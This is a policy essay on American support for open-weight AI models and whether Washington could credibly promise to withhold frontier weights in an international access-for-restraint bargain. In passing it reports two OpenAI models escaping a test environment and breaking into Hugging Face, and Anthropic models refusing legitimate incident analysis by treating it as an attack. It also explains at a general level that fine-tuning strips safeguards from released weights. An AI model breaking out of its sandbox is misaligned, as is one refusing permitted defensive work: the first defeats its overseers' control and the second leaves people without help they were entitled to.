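# American Support for Open-Weight AI and the Credibility of a Promise to Withhold Frontier Model Weights

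## What open weights are and what a bargain over them would promise

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose weights are available for anyone to download. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and whoever has them can run the model on their own computers and change how it behaves. Since 2024 the US government has declined to restrict the publication of weights, and since 2025 it has encouraged publication. Several researchers have proposed international agreements in which the leading AI states would share access to advanced models and other states would accept limits on AI in return. US policy conflicts with these proposals because it is hard to trade access to something that is free to download. The bargain depends on weights being withheld, which US policy discourages, so it is unclear whether Washington could credibly offer it.

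### What the weights are

A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a very large file of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that uses them. The program turns the user's text into numbers, combines those with the weights in billions of multiplications, and turns the result back into words. Training sets the weights. The developer's computers use the model to predict the next word of a passage, compare the prediction with the real word, and adjust each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. They repeat this across trillions of words. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science by an international group of experts. Anyone who has the finished file can copy it for almost nothing.

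A model is closed if its developer keeps the weights to itself. Customers type into an app, or their programs send requests to the developer's servers, and only the answers come back. Anthropic sold Claude 4 this way. Some developers also let customers adjust a closed model remotely, as OpenAI did with GPT-5, but the weights stay on servers the developer controls. Meta, by contrast, put the weights of Llama 4 online, and the Chinese company DeepSeek did the same with R1.

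People often call such models open source, usually incorrectly. Open-source software comes with the code a programmer needs to rebuild it and a licence that allows nearly any use. Meta has withheld the training code for its Llama models, and its licence restricts their use. A few models are fully open, with weights, code and data all free to use. The difference matters to scientists who want to reproduce a model or check what went into it, but it matters less for an agreement between states. The weights alone are enough to use and alter a model, and a licence is weak protection once they are released. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, cite allegations that Meta's models served Chinese military purposes although the licence explicitly forbade it.

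People usually alter a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little more on a small set of chosen examples. This costs little because it starts from the weights that the expensive original training produced. A company can fine-tune a general model to draft legal documents, write up medical notes, or handle a minority language that the original developer neglected. This is a large part of why people want open weights. Another reason is privacy, since a hospital that runs a model on its own machines can use it without sending patient data to anyone.

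### Why nobody can take a release back

Fine-tuning can also remove a model's safeguards. The developer of a closed model trains it to refuse harmful requests, runs separate filters over the questions and the answers, and can watch for abuse and close accounts. Someone who runs downloaded weights has no account to close and can leave the filters off. Only the trained refusals remain, and because they are stored in the weights, further training on examples of compliance changes them. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, judges that users can trivially disable the safeguards that ship with an open model, though it still finds them useful against accidents and unsophisticated users. Fine-tuning on ordinary data can also weaken refusals by accident.

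The largest open models need a lot of computing power and skill to run and fine-tune. The danger of deliberate misuse therefore lies mainly with well-resourced groups, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), of the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI, point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. But a group that has made an unsafeguarded version can publish it, and then nobody else has to repeat the work. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is a sturdier defence, because fine-tuning then has less to restore, though the model may also lose some useful knowledge.

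Once the weights are public, the developer cannot recall them. Sites that host models, such as Hugging Face and GitHub, can take a file down, which stops many casual users but doesn't affect copies that people have already saved or posted elsewhere. Flaws are also harder to fix. The operator of a closed model can fix a flaw for every customer at once, while the publisher of an open model can only offer a new version and hope that people switch. Tse and colleagues note that a developer can open a closed model at any time but can never reverse that decision.

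The effects of releasing a model's weights extend beyond the developer's country. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore treats the misuse of open-weight models as a matter of shared international interest. That is one reason a foreign government might care whether American companies publish the weights of their most capable models, and might want a promise about it.

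### The bargain in its simplest form

In a restraint bargain, some states accept limits in return for access or other benefits, and the leading AI states withhold dangerous weights. For example, a state with no developer near the frontier (the highest capability any developer has reached), such as Brazil, might promise to hold its own AI industry to agreed safety rules, to let others check its large data centres, and not to help outsiders build dangerous systems. In return, a leading state would promise Brazil the use of its advanced models on good terms. It would also promise to keep the weights of dangerous models, including those of its own companies, out of public circulation.

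O'Keefe (2024) develops an American version in *Chips for Peace*. Members would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of safe AI with states that would otherwise miss out, and work together to keep high-risk models away from non-members. The sharing would compensate states for what they give up under the rules. O'Keefe would enforce the scheme mainly through control of AI chips, but suggests that export controls could also be extended to the weights of models known to present a large risk. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, describe the same trade as a "Grand Bargain", with access to AI's benefits conditional on joining safety agreements. The technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) makes a much stricter proposal, under which states would halt work on superintelligence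 altogether. The reward for joining includes supervised use of the coalition's computing clusters and safe AI applications.

In all of these, the form of access matters. If the leader gives Brazil the weights, Brazil can break the agreement the next day and keep them, a danger O'Keefe raises. If Brazil instead uses the model through servers the leader controls, the leader can watch for misuse and cut Brazil off. Hosted access helps hold an agreement together mainly because the leader can take it away.

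If someone publishes the weights of a comparable model, Brazil can have most of what the leader promised without accepting any limits, so the threat to cut Brazil off loses its force. Countries that never joined get the same model on the same day, without the limits that Brazil accepted. And if the model is dangerous, Brazil also loses the protection it expected from everyone else's restraint.

Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that benefit sharing may be redundant, and list this first among their five challenges to it. They wrote in early 2025 that most of the world already had free access to downloadable models near the frontier.

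*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) offers a way to quantify the loss. It assumes that each actor denied a withheld model finds an adequate substitute at a random time, at a constant rate of λ per year, whether through its own research, theft, or a foreign release. The chance that the actor still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt). If the withheld model is worth q to that actor, releasing it then would add q × e^(−λt) on average, because it adds nothing for an actor who already has a substitute.

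Commey wrote this about attackers and defenders in computer security, but the same arithmetic applies to a state weighing an offer of access. The leader can sell only the advantage over whatever the buyer could get anyway. Commey assumes that defenders find a substitute at a rate of 0.70 a year, an illustrative figure that nobody has measured for states. At that rate, the average wait for a substitute is about 1.43 years, and half of the expected advantage has gone after one year and three-quarters after two. If someone publishes a comparable model, the wait ends at once, and the advantage falls to whatever the leader's hosted service still offers in price and convenience.

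This matters less for two reasons. First, the leader can promise access to each new model as it comes. The bargain then depends on how far closed models stay ahead of open ones, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* put at less than a year. Second, model access is only part of the offer. Dennis and colleagues also list chips, training data, technical help and money. A free download replaces none of these, and it probably makes chips more attractive, since a country needs them to run the model.

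### When such an offer is credible

For the offer to be worth anything, Brazil has to believe it. Belief here comes down to three tests.

The first is whether the leading state can deliver. Washington would be promising weights that mostly belong to private companies, so it would need some legal or practical control over what those companies publish. The weights would also have to be safe from theft. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported no confirmed, public case of stolen weights as of December 2025, but it warned that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. Even if every American company complied, promised access would lose value if a Chinese or other foreign company published an equivalent model the following month.

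Next, the state needs a reason to keep the promise after it has got what it wanted. International commitments often have no court to enforce them, and countries have a poor record on generosity. Dennis and colleagues report that only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the United Nations target for foreign aid in 2023. A weakly enforced promise therefore has to benefit the state that keeps it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives an exact condition for a different but related case, a pause in frontier AI between two rivals. Cooperation can hold when the monitoring needed to deter a secret breakout costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. Even then it may not last, because as computing power grows, a secret project reaches the frozen frontier sooner and the other side has less time to respond. In one of Gan's worked examples, cooperation is supportable only through month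 18.9. Publishing weights can bring a country customers and influence, so a government that counts those as gains has a standing reason to break a promise to withhold them.

The last test is whether the promise will survive a change of government, and this is where the irreversibility of release weakens it most. A promise to withhold weights has to hold for as long as the weights are dangerous. If a later administration drops the rule, even briefly, companies can publish everything that earlier administrations held back, and the next administration cannot undo it. Brazil also cannot recover the years it would have spent building its own AI industry if it gives them up for access that later stops. Dennis and colleagues warn that a recipient in this position could end up more dependent on outsiders than it was before the deal.

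An offer can pass one of these tests and fail another. A president might sincerely want the bargain and see a clear national interest in it, yet have no power to stop a company from publishing a model's weights. Congress might grant that power in a law that the next Congress repeals.

People who disagree about open weights tend to have different concerns. Some, including the signatories of Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), want policymakers to promote American open models as a key to keeping the country's technological lead, as Fortune (2026) reported. Others, including Özcan and colleagues, support withholding the most capable weights and would let developers publish a model only when there is credible evidence that its risks are manageable. Anthropic's chief executive takes a position close to this in Amodei (2026), *Our position on open-weights models*, which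 opposes a ban but reserves the words "public good" for open models without dangerous capabilities. Governments outside the leading group object that a club of advanced states that decides who may hold powerful AI can deepen the division between those states and everyone else, even if Washington keeps its offer. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) traces this criticism to the nuclear regime.

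## What the US government has said and done about open weights

In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI. Part of the order directed the Secretary of Commerce to consult the Secretary of State and report to the president on what the government should do about open-weight models. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications and internet policy, did the work. It asked for public comments in February 2024, received 332, held two public events, and published its report on July 30, 2024. The Trump administration has since kept some of the report's recommendations and dropped the others.

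### NTIA's answer in 2024

NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) covers only large models that could do serious harm, which Biden's order called dual-use foundation models. These models are trained on broad data, have at least tens of billions of parameters (roughly, weights), and are highly skilled at tasks that threaten security or public health, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon or automating cyberattacks. A model also counts if someone could easily modify it to have that skill, even if its safeguards block the dangerous tasks. NTIA recognized that the minimum size was already becoming outdated. Meta's Llama 3 8B, with about eight billion parameters, is too small to meet the definition, but it beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on a number of benchmarks.

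NTIA judged these models by marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. It counted a risk only if the risk remained after comparison with closed models, other technologies, and open weights already available. For example, if a model helps criminals write convincing phishing emails, publishing its weights adds nothing if a closed model, a search engine or a much smaller model would help them just as much. If equally capable weights are already on the internet, publishing another set changes little, and a ban would come too late. NTIA applied the same comparisons to the benefits of open weights.

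A developer could abuse this method by publishing one dangerous model and then excusing the next because the first is already out. NTIA warned against that reasoning, writing that the existence of unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another. Still, the comparisons don't by themselves detect a series of releases that each add a little to the one before.

By these standards, the evidence in 2024 was thin. NTIA found that no model, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than the internet already did. It called the added risk of cyberattacks unclear, partly because attackers could already get capable hacking tools for free. The clearest harm that had already occurred was people using open models to make sexual abuse images of children and fake nudes of real people. Those models had far fewer than ten billion parameters, so a rule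 aimed at large models would not have covered them.

NTIA therefore recommended no restrictions for the time being, though it did not find that open weights are safe. It judged that the evidence could not show either that restrictions were appropriate then or that they never would be. It argued that an immediate ban would cut off the research that produces the missing evidence, and would do little good if other countries kept publishing weights. Some commenters also argued that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights, as some courts have held for open-source software.

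NTIA also decided against leaving openness alone or promoting it with subsidies and procurement rules, because it thought either approach would limit officials' ability to understand the risks as they developed. It chose to monitor those risks instead and set out a three-step programme.

The government would begin by collecting evidence. It would encourage audits of the leading closed models, and require them where it had the authority, because open models are likely to gain the same capabilities within months or years. It would set criteria for which models need testing before their weights are released, and publish the results as far as possible. For each risk it identified, it would keep a set of warning indicators, a threshold for each indicator, and a list of possible responses.

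Officials would then evaluate that evidence. NTIA wanted them to measure the "policymaking runway", its term for the open–closed gap. This is the time between a closed model reaching a capability and an open-weight model matching it. Because nobody can recall published weights, the government has only that time to act.

If the thresholds were crossed and the marginal risks substantially outweighed the benefits, the government would act. It might ban a model's release entirely, allow public access only through a hosted service, or bar model-hosting sites from carrying the weights. It might also leave the weights unrestricted and instead control, for example, the laboratory materials needed to make a weapon. NTIA thought existing statutes such as the Export Administration Act might authorize restrictions on access, but it did not examine the law in detail.

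NTIA itself described a weakness in the programme. Most research on these models covers ones already released, so it gives little help in predicting future ones. Unless monitoring improved, the evidence that would justify withholding weights might appear only after somebody had built or released the dangerous model. NTIA also wrote that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of these risks or respond to them effectively. Its recommendation not to restrict open weights was therefore conditional on somebody building the capacity to detect when restrictions became necessary.

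The agency emphasized openness more in its publicity than in the report. In a fact sheet issued the same day, NTIA (2024) presented its recommendations as support for making the key components of powerful AI models widely available. It put the possible restrictions at the bottom of the page.

### What NTIA made of foreign users

NTIA's *Geopolitical Considerations*, the report's chapter on foreign use of American weights, begins with the dangers. Rival states, which NTIA called countries of concern, could build American models into military and intelligence systems without the developers being able to see it. Open weights could also weaken American chip controls. Washington limits sales of advanced chips to slow the training of advanced models abroad, and a country that can download a finished model has less need to train one. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told NTIA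 that leading Chinese laboratories had already used the architecture and training process of Meta's Llama to train models that performed about as well.

OpenAI told NTIA that it had worked with Microsoft to find and disrupt hackers working for foreign states who were using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and that it could not have done this if the weights had been public. NTIA accepted that hosted access had helped. It also noted that the hackers were using closed models, which suggests that adversaries may do so even when open ones are available. The case therefore provides little evidence of how much an adversary gains from open weights.

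On the other hand, NTIA expected open American models to win users abroad. Countries that could build on them might not create their own, and developing countries might make less use of models from rival states. Wide use would help the US government set international norms for AI. Publishing weights would also please partners that support open models, including South Korea, Taiwan, the Philippines, France and Poland, according to NTIA. NTIA hoped that technology built on American models would reflect democratic values, but conceded that this was "not a given".

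The chapter does not settle which side outweighs the other, and NTIA called the contribution of American open models to rivals' military and civil technology unknown. Its reasoning both weakens and supports the case for a restraint bargain. If the United States can win foreign users by giving models away, it gets part of what it might have bargained for without asking anything in return. But NTIA also argued that American restrictions would fail if other capable countries did not match them, and it urged the government to prioritize international collaboration on open models. That is half of the argument for an agreement, but the chapter does not discuss the other half, offering access in exchange for restraint.

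### The AI Action Plan of 2025

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration's diffusion rule put export controls on advanced closed weights but not on published ones. President Trump revoked Biden's order the same month. On July 23, the White House released *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, which has a section titled "Encourage Open-Source and Open-Weight AI" (AGORA, *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025).

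The section gives three practical reasons to support open models. Startups can adapt them without depending on the company that made them, businesses and government bodies can keep sensitive data in-house, and academics often need a model's weights and training data to do rigorous experiments. The section adds that open models could become global standards in some areas of business and in academic research, and "for that reason, they also have geostrategic value". The administration concluded that the country needs leading open models "founded on American values". NTIA had also hoped for foreign adoption, but unlike this section, it listed the dangers as well.

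What the government would do about it is more modest:

- It would help to create a financial market for computing power, so that startups and academics could buy it without signing the long contracts that large cloud companies often demand.
- It would work with technology companies to give researchers more computing, models, data and software through the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a pilot programme for sharing such things.
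- It would turn that pilot into a lasting operation.
- It would publish a new national strategy for AI research.
- NTIA would bring together interested parties to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt open models.

None of these measures requires anyone to publish weights, pays companies to do so, or penalises those that refuse. The plan calls the decision "fundamentally up to the developer" and commits the government only to a "supportive environment". Cheaper computing might help a university or a small company train an open model, but it would give a company that makes its money by selling access to a frontier model little extra reason to publish the weights.

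Some coverage made the plan sound stronger than it was. Reuters' *White House unveils artificial intelligence policy plan* (2025) reported that the plan called for developers to make open models freely available for anyone in the world to download and modify. The plan's section on open models begins with nearly the same words, but uses them to explain what an open model is. The Open Source Initiative's *White House releases AI Action Plan, includes Open Source* was closer to the text. It pointed readers to the section on openness and picked out recommendations to watch as the administration carried them out.

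The larger change from 2024 is that the open-model section includes no threshold above which the government would want weights held back, and no plan to look for one. The plan still covers risk assessment elsewhere. AGORA's summary lists national security assessments and biosecurity measures among its priorities, and the plan calls for several agencies to gather intelligence on foreign frontier projects. One of them is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, which was also assigned to check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points. But the open-model section does not connect any of this work to a decision about releasing American weights. It gives NTIA, which wrote the monitoring programme a year earlier, the task of encouraging adoption.

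### The June 2026 order and the August exemption

By 2026 the administration was worried about what advanced models could do to computer networks. Trump was due to sign an order on the subject on May 21 but put it off, saying he disliked "certain aspects" of it. The delay reportedly followed calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). Trump signed a narrower version on June 2.

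The White House's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), tells several agencies to develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations, and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models reach that level. Developers can then volunteer to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The government and the developer choose those partners together, and the partners get early access so they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

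The order doesn't mention open weights, but one clause affects them. Under that clause, nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or permit for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of new models. Releasing open weights is a form of publication, so officials cannot use this order to stop it. The clause protects closed models equally, and it doesn't rule out restrictions under other laws.

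The exemption came two months later, on August 4, when White House officials showed technology companies the voluntary framework that the order had called for. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) cited several people briefed on the meetings, who said the framework defined a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. That definition leaves out every open model, however capable. The framework also stated that nothing in it should restrict open models once developers had released them. POLITICO's *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported much the same from three people familiar with the policy.

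Accounts differ slightly on which open models are exempt from review. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) describes an exemption for models made by American companies, while the definition Axios reported has no such limit. The difference matters little in practice, because the framework relies on developers who choose to cooperate with Washington. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy as saying that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for leading Chinese open models such as Kimi K3 or Qwen.

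During the 30-day review, a company would have to limit its own employees' access to the model, store it in a high-security environment, and log who used it. Companies are free to refuse, although some industry representatives thought it risky to release a model without review, according to *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. A company that publishes its weights avoids these requirements. This advantage is probably too small to make OpenAI or Anthropic give away a leading model, but it is odd to favor open weights this way, since the developer of a closed model can still fix or withdraw it after release.

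Nobody in government has publicly explained the choice, but two explanations fit. One is that open models did not yet match the top American models, as Dahlkamp and colleagues noted, and a review of dangerous capabilities would naturally start with the most capable systems. Attention that week was also on closed models, because OpenAI had just disclosed that two of its own had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. The other explanation is that the administration wanted more American open models to compete with Chinese ones, a possibility raised in Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*. Staff from Nvidia, a large American publisher of open models, took part in the meetings, and its chief executive had seen Trump the week before. These contacts are suggestive, but they do not show that Nvidia obtained the exemption.

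Later events support the first explanation. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) cites people familiar with the August 4 meeting, who said officials told companies they might extend the framework to open models. Xinhua also reported that exempt models might face review later if their capabilities made a breakthrough. By August 13 the idea had apparently become a plan. *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (PYMNTS, 2026) relayed a WIRED report that the White House was preparing to include open models once they reached frontier-level capability. Including them would bring the framework much closer to what NTIA had proposed, but it would still be voluntary, and testing models before release does not amount to a promise to withhold those that fail.

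All of this rests on anonymous sources, because the White House has kept the framework secret. It was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders could not check whether it included the planned change. In the same article, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute accepted that the tests might need to stay classified but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works". Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation filed a freedom of information request, and Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, called the secrecy disappointing.

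A foreign government deciding whether to rely on American restraint would want to read the rule that is supposed to produce it. Here the reported rule changed, or was about to change, within nine days under the same president.

One part of the framework resembles an offer of access. Trusted partners get early access to a covered model, which nobody can download. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear who would qualify, or whether any foreign government could. The European Union declined to comment, and Britain did not respond.

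### The technology list and the open-model bill

Later in August the White House published a 24-page strategy for science and technology in national security, which Stan (2026) reviewed in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*. The strategy names 15 critical areas that the United States intends to lead. One is AI and autonomy, but open-weight AI is not among its 12 subfields, and the phrase "open weights" does not appear in the document. The omission is not enough to show a retreat from the Action Plan, because the strategy says its lists are not comprehensive, and it sorts technologies by what they do, whereas openness is a way of distributing a model. A change in policy would be more likely to appear in the separate AI plan that the White House science office was still due to produce.

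Meanwhile, Congress moved towards promoting open models. On September 1, a subcommittee of the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, which Legis1 lists as H.R. 10152. Its sponsor, Rep. Gabe Evans (2026), described it as a way to compete with China while encouraging some guardrails for consumers. The bill would require the Commerce Department to support the adoption and use of American open models, identify obstacles to them, and coordinate with American companies. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) adds that the bill would publicise the risks of using Chinese models.

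The bill would turn the Action Plan's encouragement into a legal duty, which a later administration would find harder to drop. Like the plan, it mainly promotes the use of open models. Nothing its sponsor or the press has described would compel a company to publish weights. The bill had passed a subcommittee but still needed approval from the full committee, the House, the Senate and the president. That autumn, even bills further along were stuck. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by September 17. Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress begins in January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

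Binding safety rules also stalled in September, when Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The executive branch kept to voluntary measures. On September 29 Trump signed an accord on frontier model safety with the heads of the leading AI companies, though he had called warnings about AI safety a "hoax" earlier that month. By then OpenAI and Anthropic had pledged to slow their development of new models. The accord shows that the administration can get leading developers to negotiate, which any bargain on restraint would require, but it does not bind them or the next president.

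### Where policy discourages restraint, and whether anyone is watching

Federal policy does almost nothing to discourage an American company from keeping its weights private. The Action Plan leaves the choice to the company. The June order treats open and closed models alike, and the technology strategy does not mention the subject. Only the August exemption encourages publication, by sparing open models a review that closed models may face, and the administration reportedly intended to narrow it.

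These policies discourage the officials who would have to enforce a restraint bargain. The Action Plan commits them to creating a supportive environment for open models and treats foreign use of those models as a strategic gain. The order disclaims any power to license publication, and the framework reportedly disclaims any restriction on open models after release. H.R. 10152 would add a duty to promote the use of open models. None of these would legally prevent a future promise to withhold dangerous weights. But an official who made one would be asking the Commerce Department to promote open models while holding some of them back, with no published threshold for deciding which.

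NTIA's monitoring was supposed to supply that threshold, and parts of the programme exist. CAISI tests models, and it began as the AI Safety Institute, whose planned tests NTIA had hoped to use. The June order's classified cyber test is close to the indicator and threshold that NTIA wanted for each risk. Even the August framework fits part of the design, because NTIA saw tests of leading closed models as an early warning of what open models would soon be able to do.

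The rest of what NTIA recommended is missing, as far as the public record shows. NTIA wanted a portfolio covering many risks, but the order's test covers one. It also wanted models tested before their weights were released, with results published where possible, but the framework exempted open models and is secret. The order, the plan and the reported framework do not assign anyone to track the gap between open and closed models and warn when it is closing, or set out what the government would do if an open model crossed the threshold.

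Congress has considered filling some of these gaps. A draft House bill, described by Cybersecurity Dive, would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, examine the protection of model weights and the security of the open-source ecosystem. In June 2026 the House science committee approved a bill to establish the testing body CAISI in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Until such a bill passes, a future administration can close CAISI without asking Congress.

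## The case for spreading American open models

In July 2026, supporters of open weights feared that the US government was about to turn against open models. The Beijing company Moonshot AI had just released Kimi K3, a free-to-download model that rivalled the best American ones. The administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open models (Forlini, 2026, *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*). On July 24, a group of companies led by Microsoft responded with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, shared it in his first post on X.

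### What the signatories asked for

The signatories compare AI today to software in the 1980s, when open-source programmers challenged the belief that progress required companies to tightly control their code. They want policymakers to give startups and researchers more computing power, which the AI Action Plan had already promised, and to invest in shared datasets and testing tools. They also defend distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs, and want the law to target unlawful copying of closed models without restricting the technique.

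The signatories mainly ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". The word "premature" allows for later restrictions, but the signatories give no test for when those would be justified and propose no capability threshold. They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because a developer loses control of the weights on release and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They discuss cyberattacks but not biological weapons.

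The list of signatories grew quickly. Constantin's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (2026) counted 25 at the launch, without OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026), published the next day, counted 32, including OpenAI. By August 3 Microsoft listed more than 270, including Google, Amazon and SpaceX but still not Anthropic.

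### Users keep control of their data and tools

The signatories make the same points as the Action Plan about privacy and independence from a single supplier. They also say that a business with its own copy of the weights keeps whatever improvements it makes. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) adds that a search-and-rescue drone carrying its own model doesn't have to wait for a distant server and keeps working when the connection fails.

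The best evidence for this argument came in June 2026, when the Commerce Department required a licence for any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, to use Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by switching off Fable 5 for every user in the world, which would have been impossible if customers had already downloaded the model. Andrew Ng, who founded the Google Brain research team, wrote that many countries, including American allies, had now seen how suddenly Washington could cut them off (Ng, 2026, *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*). He expected them to invest more in open alternatives.

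### Outsiders can find flaws

When a model is closed, only its developer can examine its inner workings. The signatories argue that open weights let many more people look for weaknesses and build safeguards, as programmers do with open-source software.

Brookings gives an example from the July break-in at Hugging Face by two OpenAI models. Hugging Face's staff tried to investigate with Anthropic's closed models, Claude Opus and Fable, but these refused much of the work because their safeguards treated analysing an attack the same as launching one. The staff then used an Nvidia-compressed version of GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, which helped them work out how the intrusion had happened.

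The case shows that model safeguards can hinder defenders. It is weaker evidence that defenders need open weights, since a closed developer could give vetted security teams a version that refuses less. But a company under attack may not have time to apply for access.

The comparison with open-source software is also incomplete, because a programmer can read code line by line but nobody can read billions of weights that way. Wang Zhiyuan (2026), in a commentary on the Chinese site Huxiu, points out that the signatories start from the claim that open software is safer because people can read it, and conclude that open models are safer because people can test them. Testing is still valuable, and researchers can test a model more thoroughly when they have its weights. Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026) argues for going further and making models fully open source. But finding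 a flaw after release may do more to improve the next model than to fix copies people have already downloaded.

### Power is spread more widely

If a few companies control the most capable models, a failure at one of them affects everyone who depends on it. Brookings also warns of regulatory capture, in which large companies shape the rules so that newcomers cannot compete. Nathan Lambert, who trains open models at the research institute Ai2 and writes the newsletter Interconnects, accuses Anthropic of this. *6 months to live for open models* (Lambert, 2026) argues that Anthropic's campaign against Chinese distillation would, if it succeeded, remove its cheapest competitors from the American market.

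Dean Ball, another policy writer, worries more about the state. He expects governments to try to control advanced AI, partly for bad reasons, because it will matter so much to free speech and national security. In Interconnects' *Dean Ball on open models and government control*, he calls open weights the "insurance policy" against such control.

Artzi (2026) points out in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that volunteers can write open-source software in their own time, but training a model also takes costly hardware and energy. Lambert concedes that open models are hard to fund and expects them to fall further behind. Publishing weights therefore lets many people use and adapt a model, but only those who can afford the training can create a leading one.

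### If Americans don't supply them, Chinese developers will

This argument has the most influence in Washington, and adoption figures support it. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models. Chinese models passed American ones in total downloads in the summer of 2025, and by March 2026 they led by 1.15 billion to 723 million. In February 2026, 70 percent of new adapted versions were built on Chinese models, up from 10 percent in November 2023. On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, Chinese models handled 72.7 percent of the text processed by leading open models in January.

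Supporters conclude that American restrictions would mainly change whose models people use. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* argues that ending American open-weight development would probably not slow China and would push the world towards Chinese models. Lambert likewise argues that if a dangerous model stays legal in China, criminals elsewhere can easily get it. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) calls Chinese developers the "global default" for open weights and proposes a legal safe harbour for American releases.

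Download counts are a rough measure because automated systems fetch the same files repeatedly, and a company that downloads a model once counts once even if it serves the model to millions of customers. Lambert and Brand acknowledge both problems but find that their other measures show the same trend. They also find that American models can still attract users. Among large models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super drew roughly 17 to 20 times the downloads expected for their size.

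The argument also assumes that Chinese developers will keep publishing. In October 2026 Beijing announced draft export controls. The think tank CNAS, in *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, read them as a sign of a possible shift away from China's long support for open weights. If China did restrict releases, the United States would give up less by withholding its own weights and would achieve more by doing so.

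Even if China changes nothing, the supply race is an argument only against unilateral American restraint. Lambert himself writes that a global agreement is the only way to put a ceiling on open models, though he thinks the world is not close to one. A restraint bargain would answer this objection if it included China, but not if it were only between Washington and countries such as Brazil.

### What this means for diplomacy

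On this view, a country gains influence when the rest of the world builds on its technology. Most governments, universities and startups will never train a frontier model, so they will adapt an open one to their own languages and laws and build public services on it. Just Security expects the country that supplies those models to earn the commercial returns and have lasting influence over security and technical standards. Munga (2026), in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa*, writes that African developers pick models for affordability, access and agency, while Washington concentrates on the race to the frontier.

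On this view, a promise to withhold weights looks like a poor trade. The United States would lose users to a Chinese competitor, and in return it might get limits on AI from countries that were unlikely to build a dangerous model anyway.

The hosted access it offered might not appeal to them either. Ball says foreign governments already fear that an American president will switch off the closed models they use. In his example, a president angry with Brazil could add to tariffs or sanctions by disabling every Brazilian public service that relies on American closed models. The power to cut off access would let Washington enforce a restraint bargain, but it also gives Brazil a reason to refuse one. Boston Global Forum's *CNAS Insight* (2026), a summary of work by Ruby Scanlon and Vivek Chilukuri, reports that many countries want to define AI sovereignty for themselves and have less interest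 in Washington's version.

It is unclear how much influence a supplier gains by publishing a model, since a country can keep the weights and ignore the supplier. The supplier still has some weaker influence, because engineers get used to its tools and users may want its next version.

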